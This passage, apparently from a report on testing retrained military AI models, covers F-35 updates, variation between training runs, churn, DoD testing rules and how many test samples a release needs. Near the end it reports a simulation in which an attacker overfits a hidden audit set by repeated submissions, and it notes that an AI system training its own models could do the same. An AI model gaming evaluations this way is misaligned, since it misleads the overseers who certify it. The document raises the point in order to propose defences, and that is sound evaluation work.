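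Masiello also defended the program's output, saying it had fielded 22 Block 4 capabilities, seven of them in the previous year's upgrade, and planned six more for that summer (Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript, *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*, 2026). This seems to contradict DOT&E's finding of no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Both could be right if the seven arrived in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year ended.

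The share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Masiello told the senators that TR-3 "is not a degrader" of readiness, but Air Force officials told GAO that their service's rate fell in fiscal 2025 partly because software delays left new jets unable to perform missions. They also cited scarce parts and corrosion work.

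### How much the release schedule explains

Most of the evidence about the 158 jets concerns hardware, so they don't prove that frequent releases ruin a combat aircraft. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the main computer's design was immature, and its supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems. Program officials considered that problem solved by July 2025, but they did not expect to finish a new set of sensors, which detects missiles and shows the pilot the surroundings, until 2026. A slower software schedule would have run into the same hardware problems. The TR-3 software was also unstable, but Lockheed was moving a large body of existing functions to new computers, which is a very different job from releasing a small update.

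The program also kept building jets around equipment that engineers had not finished developing. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2024), Schmidt called this overlap between development and production the most critical challenge for Block 4.

Lockheed's contract gave it a weak incentive to deliver F-35s on time. The company could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of the bonus for on-time delivery. In 2024 it delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days. GAO recommended changing the contract's incentives, which would have been a problem however often software was released.

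The best evidence about the six-month release interval comes from 2018 to 2020, when the program was releasing software for computers already in the aircraft. Under that deadline, 30R04 overran, the program abandoned 30R05, and squadrons found faults that testers had little chance to catch. But DOT&E mostly blamed a shortage of laboratories and test aircraft, and development processes that could not keep up. A program with enough laboratories and test aircraft might have managed six months.

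30R08 had twice the time and did much worse, but this result is harder to interpret because most of the developmental test aircraft had received TR-3 computers by then. DOT&E concluded that the program could not repair the old software and develop the new software at the same time.

### Mission data files

The F-35 also receives updates that are closer to retraining. The aircraft needs a library of known radars, both friendly and hostile, to recognise a radar from its signal. Mission data files contain this library and control how the sensors search. These files are data, separate from the flight software's code. Engineers compile them into a package called a mission data load.

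The U.S. Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds one load for each major region and another for testing and training. When intelligence shows that an enemy radar has changed, the laboratory has to revise the load, even if the flight software stays the same. It then checks the result by feeding simulated radar signals into F-35 equipment.

In 2020 this test bench had too few channels to reproduce signals as dense as those an F-35 would meet near a well-defended country. DOT&E reported that the laboratory had recently gone from three high-quality signal channels to eight on each of its two test lines, but the program office's own 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. Some of the laboratory's equipment also failed to pass signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air. The program office had nevertheless cut funding for flight-testing new loads, which left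 the laboratory as the main check.

DOT&E treats tests of these loads as operational testing under its oversight, so the Pentagon already has a precedent for requiring operational tests when an update changes only data.

A team that retrains a vehicle-recognition model could borrow from this arrangement by keeping a permanent test set of labelled images, adding the difficult cases from every past failure, and running each new model against all of them before release. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI also calls for regression testing. The team would probably have the laboratory's problems too. Its test images might be easier than those the model would see in combat, and if units used several kinds of camera, each kind would need its own tests, just as the laboratory has to support several versions of the F-35's hardware.

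The comparison fails when someone tries to inspect the update. A simplified library entry might list a radar's frequency range, pulse length and the gap between pulses. An analyst can check those numbers against an intelligence report and correct a wrong one. If a new entry's ranges overlap with those of an older entry, the aircraft may confuse the two radars, but an engineer can search for overlaps before anyone flies with the new load.

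Engineers cannot check a retrained model's weights this way, because they cannot find a weight that means "camouflage netting" and correct it. The Eglin laboratory tests a library that people can read, whereas the model's developers have to learn almost everything about the model from tests. They would need a larger and more varied test bench than Eglin's, which the F-35 program had not fully funded.

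## Retraining experiments: why the same pipeline yields models that behave differently

A training pipeline consists of the data, the code that prepares them, the training program and its settings. Running the same pipeline twice usually produces two models with nearly the same accuracy but different weights. The models also disagree about some inputs, and on unfamiliar inputs one can be much worse than the other. These differences, called run-to-run variation, matter for certification because the model that passed a test is only one of many the pipeline could have produced.

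Most of the evidence comes from civilian experiments on public photographs and text. The causes should be the same for drone video, but the size of the effects may differ.

### Sources of variation

Training a neural network normally starts from random weights. The program runs the network on small batches of examples in shuffled order and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Many pipelines also flip or crop images at random. A number called the seed determines all these random choices.

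Hardware arithmetic also adds variation. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and may combine them in a different order each time. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of speed tests for training systems, lists this among the causes of run-to-run variation. In one of its tests, which trains a program to play Go, training times varied considerably even when the seed stayed the same.

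Errors this small matter because training amplifies them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every other source of randomness, copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly and trained both identically. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the two copies towards different solutions, but the same change made later did not.

Controlling only one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models under each of three conditions and measured the spread in their final prediction error. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

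A team that fixes the seed, software and hardware can often come close to reproducing a model, which would help investigators after an accident. In tests of *LODESTAR* (2026), a method for choosing between a language model's answers, a second run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010. When only the grouping and order of the training questions changed, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.0054.

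But teams retrain because they have new data, and new pictures change the batches from the start, so reusing the old seed no longer keeps the new model close to the old one. Some of the model's answers should also change, because the new data change what it ought to learn. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that a new model is most likely to lose correct answers when developers add new categories. Adding "ambulance" as a separate label is therefore probably riskier than adding more pictures of tanks.

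### Equal scores, different failures

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's BERT language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

On new sentences of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst copies behaved as if a sentence must follow whenever it reuses the same words. That shortcut works well enough on the familiar sentences that the standard test did not detect it.

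D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave a general account of such failures. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their examples, early case counts in an epidemic show only how fast infections grow, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with infections lasting ten days gives growth of 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 a day. A rate of 0.4 with infections lasting five days gives 0.4 − 1/5, which is also 0.2. Both fit the early data equally well, but in the standard epidemic model about 30% of people are infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second.

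The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so the developers could not have used the standard test to pick the copy that handled pixelation best.

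On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects, because the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Better models seem to reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. Copies of a larger network with far more pre-training disagreed on 6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet.

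In a medical experiment closer to the drone example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly with the camera types used in training, but their results varied more with a new type. A military unit that fits a new camera could run into the same problem.

### Churn and negative flips

Developers can measure how much a new model differs from the old one by running both on the same N inputs. Let D be the number of inputs on which their answers differ. Let F be the number of negative flips, inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Let P be the number of positive flips, where the new model corrects an old mistake. Then:

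- Churn = D / N
- Negative flip rate = F / N
- Change in accuracy = (P − F) / N

The accuracy figure contains only the difference between P and F, so large numbers of flips in each direction can cancel out.

Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 95% accurate on the same 10,000 images make 500 mistakes each. If both are wrong about an image, they gave the same answer, so they disagree only on images that exactly one of them gets wrong.

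| Mistakes the models share | Negative flips | Positive flips | Disagreements | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 5% |
| 25 | 475 | 475 | 950 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |

Accuracy is identical in every row. If each model's mistakes fell at random, the models would share about 25 mistakes. Real models share more because some images are hard for all of them.

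Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), studied churn at Google because it made improvements hard to prove. Suppose a new classifier raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If it only corrects old mistakes, the two models disagree on 1% of cases, which is the churn, and people need to label about ten of those disagreements to confirm the improvement. If the models share no mistakes, churn is 19%, and people must label almost 1,000. That much labeling would burden a program with few trained image analysts at every release.

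Measuring churn requires no labels. A military team could run both models on last week's unlabelled video and send analysts only the frames on which they disagree. This would quickly show how far the March evidence still applied in April, but it would miss mistakes that both models make.

If a retrained model makes the same number of mistakes but on different images, the change may hardly matter for some uses. But a crew that has learned to distrust the model in woodland and trust it on roads will rely on it in the wrong places if the pattern reverses. Jiang, Cotter and Rostamizadeh (2022), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, also warn that changed answers can disrupt other software that depends on the model.

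### Evidence from language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough tests of an unchanged pipeline. It compares 50 complete training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy and the order in which the models acquired skills were mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were less stable. Models with different seeds scored about 0.5 for agreement, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

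Two runs stood out as abnormal. Both were among the ten at the largest size, and in both the training error jumped suddenly. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Stronger models would probably agree with each other more often, but few laboratories can afford to train a very large model ten times to find out.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive public releases of open models with seven to nine billion weights, covering five updates. They calculated the negative flip rate as a share of the questions the old model got right, instead of all questions, so their figures are higher than the formula above would give. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

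| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change | MMLU-Pro: old correct answers lost | GSM8K: accuracy change | GSM8K: old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

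On MMLU-Pro, even the update that gained 14 points lost about a quarter of the old model's correct answers. But the old models got only 28% to 42% of those questions right, and some of their correct answers were surely lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the models that started out strong lost far less. A mature target-recognition model is probably closer to those strong models, at least on familiar images.

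Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from luck by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. Qwen's update from 2.5 to 3 raised accuracy by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse, though chance alone could have produced the number that got worse.

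For the Llama pair, Cacioli also found that a single attempt at each question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged were probably noise. Counts of negative flips based on one attempt per question, including Sheng and Lu's, are therefore rough.

These updates also changed much more than the training data. Developers often change the training method between releases, and sometimes the size of the model. The figures are therefore a better guide to replacing a military model with its next generation than to retraining it monthly.

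### How much of the variation is sampling noise?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) gives the best reason to worry less about differences between retrained models. Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The fully trained networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the luckiest scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the unluckiest.

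Jordan then split the 10,000 test photographs into halves. Networks in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their high scores had come mostly from luck with particular photographs. Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points on unlimited similar photographs, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set.

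A network's mistakes are nearly independent of one another, as if each photograph were a biased coin that every training run tosses again. About 36% of the networks recognised one difficult photograph and 61% recognised another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks should have recognised both, and 21.83% did. Across thousands of photographs, the total recognised barely changes even though many individual results do, so models can have plenty of churn and still be equally good.

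For yes-or-no classifiers, Jordan derived a simple approximation. If the error rate is e and the test has n images, the variance in test scores between runs is about e / 2n. In the drone example, the March model got 8% of 1,000 images wrong:

√(0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points.

The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the March model scores 92% and the April model scores 93%, the gain could easily be due to chance.

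Some later work supports Jordan's optimism. *Straight to Zero* (2025) repeated the training of a language model with 111 million weights and found that its average prediction error varied very little, except at the highest learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights).

Jordan also identified two exceptions. One is when fine-tuning, the process of adapting a pre-trained model to a narrower task, is unstable. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the large version of BERT, the true standard deviation was about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Newer studies have found similar instability. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice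 the usual sampling error. If mistakes had been independent, the variation could not have exceeded the sampling error, so those runs must have produced models of different quality.

The other exception is data that differ from the training set, which are common in war. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs. On sketches of the same objects it was 0.257 points, so among 50 networks one would expect to find two that differ by more than a point, which is still a small difference for many purposes. The spread on D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated photographs was about nine times that on the sketches, and on McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences it was very large. Nobody can yet predict whether a new decoy or a snowfall will produce a small spread or a large one.

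Jordan's result is therefore a good reason not to repeat an ordinary accuracy test many times for every release, but it is much less reassuring about the conditions that operational testers most need to examine.

### Certifying the pipeline instead of the model

If models change every month, officials could certify the process that makes them. Under pipeline-based assurance, examiners approve the data, training code and automated tests, and any model from that process that passes the tests can go into service.

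There is a good case for this. The pipeline changes more slowly than the models, so examiners have time to study it. They can check how people label images, whether test images have leaked into the training set and whether the system really blocks a model that fails. A fault in any of these would affect every future release, so finding it is more valuable than finding a fault in one model. Medical device regulators already approve some plans for model changes in advance.

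In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) also want testing throughout a system's life, from the model on its own to the complete system and its performance in use. They found that most published research covered only the model.

The traditional approach is stricter. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written as guidance for the Pentagon, describes a process in which an evaluator separate from the developer tests each updated model again, using data the developer has never seen. It also recommends tests on data that differ from the training set.

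Pipeline-based assurance is statistically limited because a certified pipeline can produce a range of models, and testing one model samples that range only once. According to the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, repeated training can produce different models.

Suppose a share p of the models a pipeline could produce would fail a thorough test. If testers retrain independently n times, the chance that every model passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. With 59 retrainings:

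(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 0.0495

If all 59 models pass, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the pipeline's models would fail.

| Retrainings, all of which pass | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Running 59 automatic tests may be practical for a small vision model, but no test range could run 59 operational tests with crews and a simulated enemy for one pipeline. The result would also no longer apply once new data arrived, because the pipeline would then produce a different range of models.

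The top row makes the situation look worse than it usually is. Testers normally know how similar pipelines have behaved, which can justify more confidence than one pass alone. The calculation also applies to untested models, whereas a new release that passes good tests has its own evidence. The argument for certifying pipelines therefore depends heavily on the automatic tests each release must pass.

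Those tests can catch some bad runs. If two runs in ten go wrong, as at the largest size in *PolyPythias*, three trial retrainings would all turn out fine about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the problem would be missed. But an automatic check for sudden jumps in training error could have caught both of those runs. McCoy and colleagues' worst copies of BERT would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, and only a tester who thought to swap subject and object would have caught them. Operational testers are useful to a certified pipeline partly because they find failures that developers can then write automatic tests for.

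Mathematical guarantees might eventually help. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) looks for conditions under which separately trained models must give similar answers. Its review of earlier research found no existing way to predict how closely they would agree.

### Remedies and their costs

Longer training does not easily remove the variation between models. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image networks for 50 to 2,000 passes through the data and found similar variation regardless of training length.

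Starting from the old model's weights is a better option and usually saves computing time. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, but the benefit varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies all started from the same pre-trained BERT and still diverged on swapped sentences. Reusing old weights may also keep faults that training from scratch would have removed.

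Developers can also train the new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. Cormier and colleagues replaced the training label with a blend of the true label and the old model's prediction wherever the old model was right. Churn fell in all nine experiments, generally by about 20% and in one case by 46%, with little effect on accuracy. Giving the old predictions more weight reduced churn further but made the new model slower to adopt useful changes.

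Other researchers have set an explicit limit on negative flips during training, according to a review in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). Like regression tests, this limit covers only the examples the developers have.

Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models evens out their individual differences. In one of Jordan's experiments, single networks had a mean accuracy of 87.5%, and a large group of them reached 91.2%. Each use of a five-model group takes roughly five times the computing of a single model, which might be acceptable in a headquarters but impossible on a small drone. Developers still have to test the combined system, because averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

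A team could instead keep the old model and send it the inputs on which the new one seems likely to do worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of inputs in three cases. Using the better warning signal in each case, they recovered between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also got some inputs wrong that the new one had right, and only one case showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. No warning signal worked best for every task and update, so the team would have to choose and check one again after each retraining.

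## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI, and the cost of applying it to every release

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets rules for the operational testing of AI models, including models that developers retrain after fielding. Testing must "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and continue after fielding. The manual contains no estimate of how much work this involves. If a weapon has to succeed 99 times in 100, testing every weekly release from scratch would take at least 15,548 field trials a year. Programs can greatly reduce that number, but the methods rely on assumptions that may stop being true when the model or the enemy changes.

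### Four sets of data, one of them secret

Under the manual, a program keeps four separate sets of data for its model:

- Developers train the model on the training set, which may include synthetic data.
- They use the validation set, drawn from the same population, to tune the training process.
- Developers and testers share the test set, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Testers keep the independent test set to themselves. It must have no items in common with the other sets, and it must include conditions unlike those in the training data.

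If the vehicle model misses trucks parked under trees, developers can study examples in the shared set and try to fix the problem. If testers gave them images from the independent set, developers would sensibly add those to the next training run, and a good score on them would then be weak evidence of how the model handles new images.

The independent set also has to grow, because without pictures of the new camouflage netting, testers could not use it to tell whether the April model handles netting better than the March model did.

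Besides scoring the model on images, testers must try it inside the complete system, with its crew, and consider what happens when developers compress it to fit a smaller computer. A company that puts the same model on three sizes of drone may therefore have three versions to test at every release.

### Programs set their own triggers for retesting

Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, including during the test, and which regression tests follow. They must also relate changes in performance to earlier testing. After fielding, testers must support monitoring that detects drift in time and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the vehicle model, the program would need to keep the March version ready to reinstall.

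The program manager writes the criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test. The Department of Defense manual sets no numerical threshold, such as a level of churn or a loss of accuracy. A single threshold might not suit every program, because changing 2% of a model's answers may be harmless if it sorts spare parts and serious if it picks targets. But the manual could have required each program to choose its own threshold and defend it. Instead, a manager could write criteria that require a new test only after a "significant" change, and that manager is also responsible for the schedule the test would delay. The operational test office can object when it reviews the test strategy of a program under its oversight, though Kessel Run's software went almost four years without an approved strategy.

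The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The office planned to add them once test procedures had matured. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* list still showed no changes to the manual, so it had no procedures for programs that use generative models. Test plans for other models must still account for hallucinations, even though these are a fault of generative models.

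The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate advice to developmental testers. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalize from any one test. Its recommendations include involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system can behave. Early involvement should catch faults when they are easy to fix, but the weights that are fielded still need testing.

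### When a changed weapon needs approval again

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also fall under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and they include armed systems whose software points out possible targets. The directive would not cover the same vehicle model on an unarmed surveillance drone.

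After initial operational testing, any change to such a weapon must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and look for new operating states. An armed drone, for example, might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning to base. The operational test office can order extra tests of each new or revised state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

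These rules suit conventional software better than a retrained model. Retraining usually doesn't change the list of states, so the drone still goes from searching to tracking to attacking, but it may now start tracking an ambulance. The program still has to test the change, but the condition that could trigger a full operational test may never occur.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough that the first approval no longer covers it. New camouflage is a countermeasure, so a narrowly worded approval might not cover a model retrained to deal with it. A program that expects to retrain often would benefit from saying so in its first application.

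The Department of Defense directive also favours fast updates in one respect. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the system's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For weapons that need senior approval, the approving officials must verify before fielding that developers can do this quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The text is still current as far as public records show. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest revision to January 2023, and the Department of War's *DoW Directives* list showed no change in August.

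The directive also requires a legal review when a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers must consider whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The directive's glossary does not define "modification". If the word covers every retraining, as a literal reading suggests, weekly releases would require 52 legal reviews a year. If it covers only new functions or targets, a model could become much worse at recognising ambulances without triggering a legal review.

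A workable rule probably lies in between. Lawyers could record the test results their opinion depended on, such as how often the model labels ambulances and civilian trucks as military vehicles, and repeat their review when a release does worse on any of them. Overall accuracy would be a poor trigger for a new review because it can rise while negative flips on ambulances (errors on cases the previous release got right) accumulate.

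### How many field trials a release needs

Suppose an armed drone must complete at least 99% of its missions correctly, and testers want 95% confidence that a release meets this standard. The calculation is the same as for certifying a pipeline, except that testers fly one frozen model repeatedly instead of retraining it. They need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If no evidence carries over from one release to the next, testers need 52 × 299 = 15,548 trials for a year of weekly releases.

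| Required reliability | Failure-free trials for one release | Monthly releases, trials per year | Weekly releases, trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 348 | 1,508 |
| 95% | 59 | 708 | 3,068 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,588 | 15,548 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 155,740 |

At ten trials a day, a test range would need a month to test one release at the 99% level, by which time the program would have issued four newer releases.

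Good releases would also fail this test fairly often. A drone with a true reliability of 99.9% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, so about 13 of its 52 weekly releases would fail by chance. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials.

The calculation also treats the trials as independent. If a drone flies past the same tank 299 times in the same weather, the testers have something closer to one trial than to 299.

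### Why a hidden test set wears out

Automated tests on stored images cost far less than test flights, so a program can run them on every release. But testers want to reuse the same hidden images, and each use makes the results a little less trustworthy.

If developers submitted 52 models that were all truly 92% accurate, the luckiest would score about 1.4 points above the average on a set of 1,000 images, by Jordan's estimate of the variation between training runs. If the developers then built their next model on this apparent winner, that model might inherit some of its luck. After enough rounds, they would have fitted their models to the quirks of those 1,000 images without cheating or even seeing an image.

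In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how large a test set must be to stay reliable through a planned number of uses. Continuous integration means building and testing every code change automatically, and their system does the same for models. After the planned number of uses, the system raises an alarm. The testers must then supply new examples and can give the old ones to the developers.

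The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average from a sample is likely to be from the true value. If ε is the margin of error and n the number of images:

P(measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this risk below δ, testers need n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε². For a margin of one percentage point and a risk of 5%, that is ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 labelled images. (Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version of the bound, which gives somewhat smaller numbers.)

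The testers divide the 5% risk equally among 52 models. If the developers fix all the models in advance, or never learn the results, the set needs ln(2 × 52 / 0.05) / 0.0002 ≈ 38,200 images. One set then lasts all year and needs only about twice as many images as a test of a single model.

If developers learn whether each model passed, they can use that result when they build the next one. Over 52 releases there are 2⁵² possible sequences of passes and failures, about 4.5 quadrillion, and each could have led the developers to different models. The set has to be large enough to give the right answer in every case:

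ln(2 × 2⁵² / 0.05) / 0.0002 ≈ 199,000

The logarithm keeps this from getting out of hand, because each extra release adds only about 3,500 images.

| Arrangement for 52 weekly releases | Labelled images needed in a year |
|---|---|
| One set; developers never learn the results | 38,200 |
| One set; developers learn only pass or fail | 199,000 |
| A new set for every release | 1,990,000 |

Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer images, in which testers replace the test set as soon as the result changes. If a program's releases nearly always pass, testers could keep one set until the first failure. Until then, the developers have seen only passes, so 38,200 images are enough. If releases fail often, the arrangement no longer saves images.

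All the figures for reused sets depend on developers learning only whether a model passed or failed. Explaining the failures would use up the set faster, and showing developers the images would end the guarantee. Yet explaining failures is among the most useful things testers do. The manual's shared test set partly solves this, because testers can look there for similar failures to discuss.

At five seconds per label, one person could label 199,000 images in about 35 working days, which is very little work compared with 15,548 flights. For military images, though, labeling is often easier than assembling the test data. Analysts need a reliable record of what was on the ground, and thousands of frames from one flight do not count as thousands of independent images. For a new enemy vehicle, 199,000 images may not exist.

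The average can also hide poor results on a rare category. If 1% of the 18,400 images show ambulances, the margin of error for ambulances is ten points instead of one.

### How fast the wear happens in practice

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, and ordinary developers cause much less overfitting, which here means fitting models to the quirks of a test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best model. The review found little evidence of severe overfitting from repeated use of the leaderboards. When researchers collected new pictures to replicate well-known image tests, the models' scores shifted but their relative progress largely held up. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also notes that reuse often causes less overfitting than the theory allows.

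This reassures a team that only wants to know whether the April model beats the March one. But a certificate usually includes an absolute score, such as 92% accuracy, and the absolute scores did shift.

A persistent submitter can do much more harm. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker saw only the scores of its earlier attempts on a hidden set of 200 items. With 8,000 attempts, it overfitted the set in all 20 runs. It never succeeded when the testers rounded the scores or released a new score only after a large enough improvement. No human team will submit 8,000 releases in a year, but an AI system that trains its own candidate models might make that many attempts if the test server allowed it, so a limit on submissions would be a simple precaution.

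Testers can avoid most of the problem by using new data each time. The guarantee in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds if developers freeze each candidate before testers collect a fresh sample. Drones in service could supply new images every week, though someone would still have to determine what the images show.

### Comparing each release with an earlier one

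Testers can avoid most of the labelling if they measure the change in accuracy between releases instead of measuring each release's accuracy from scratch. When two models give the same answer on at least 90% of images, any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 10% or less. The measured difference then varies much less from one sample to another, so testers need a smaller sample.

Renggli and colleagues first check the churn. If it is no more than p, they use a tighter bound for the change in accuracy. For H releases whose developers see each pass or fail, it requires about

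n = ln(4 × 2ᴴ / δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

With 52 releases, churn of up to 10%, a margin of one percentage point and a 5% risk of error, the test requires about 83,500 examples. Applying Hoeffding's bound directly to the difference in accuracy would require about 795,000. Analysts need to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, about 8,350 for a release with 10% churn. Renggli and colleagues give a lower figure of 2,188 labels per release at 99.99% confidence, but that covers a single comparison instead of a whole series.

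They tried the method on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's bound would have required 44,268 labelled examples, but the method needed no more than the 5,509 that the organisers had published. The method selected the seventh model, in line with the test scores, although the developer would have preferred the eighth.

This method assumes that the mix of images stays the same, but in a war it often changes. Testing on a pool of summer images cannot show how well either model performs in snow.

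Small losses can also add up. If each release is allowed to be half a point less accurate than the one before, a model released weekly could lose 26 points in a year without failing a single comparison. Testers can prevent this by comparing every release with the last version that went through a full operational test. Churn against that version will probably grow as new data accumulate, and once it passes 10% the program would have to hold another full test or label far more images. A rule like this would provide the numerical trigger that the manual lacks.

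### Reducing the number of flights

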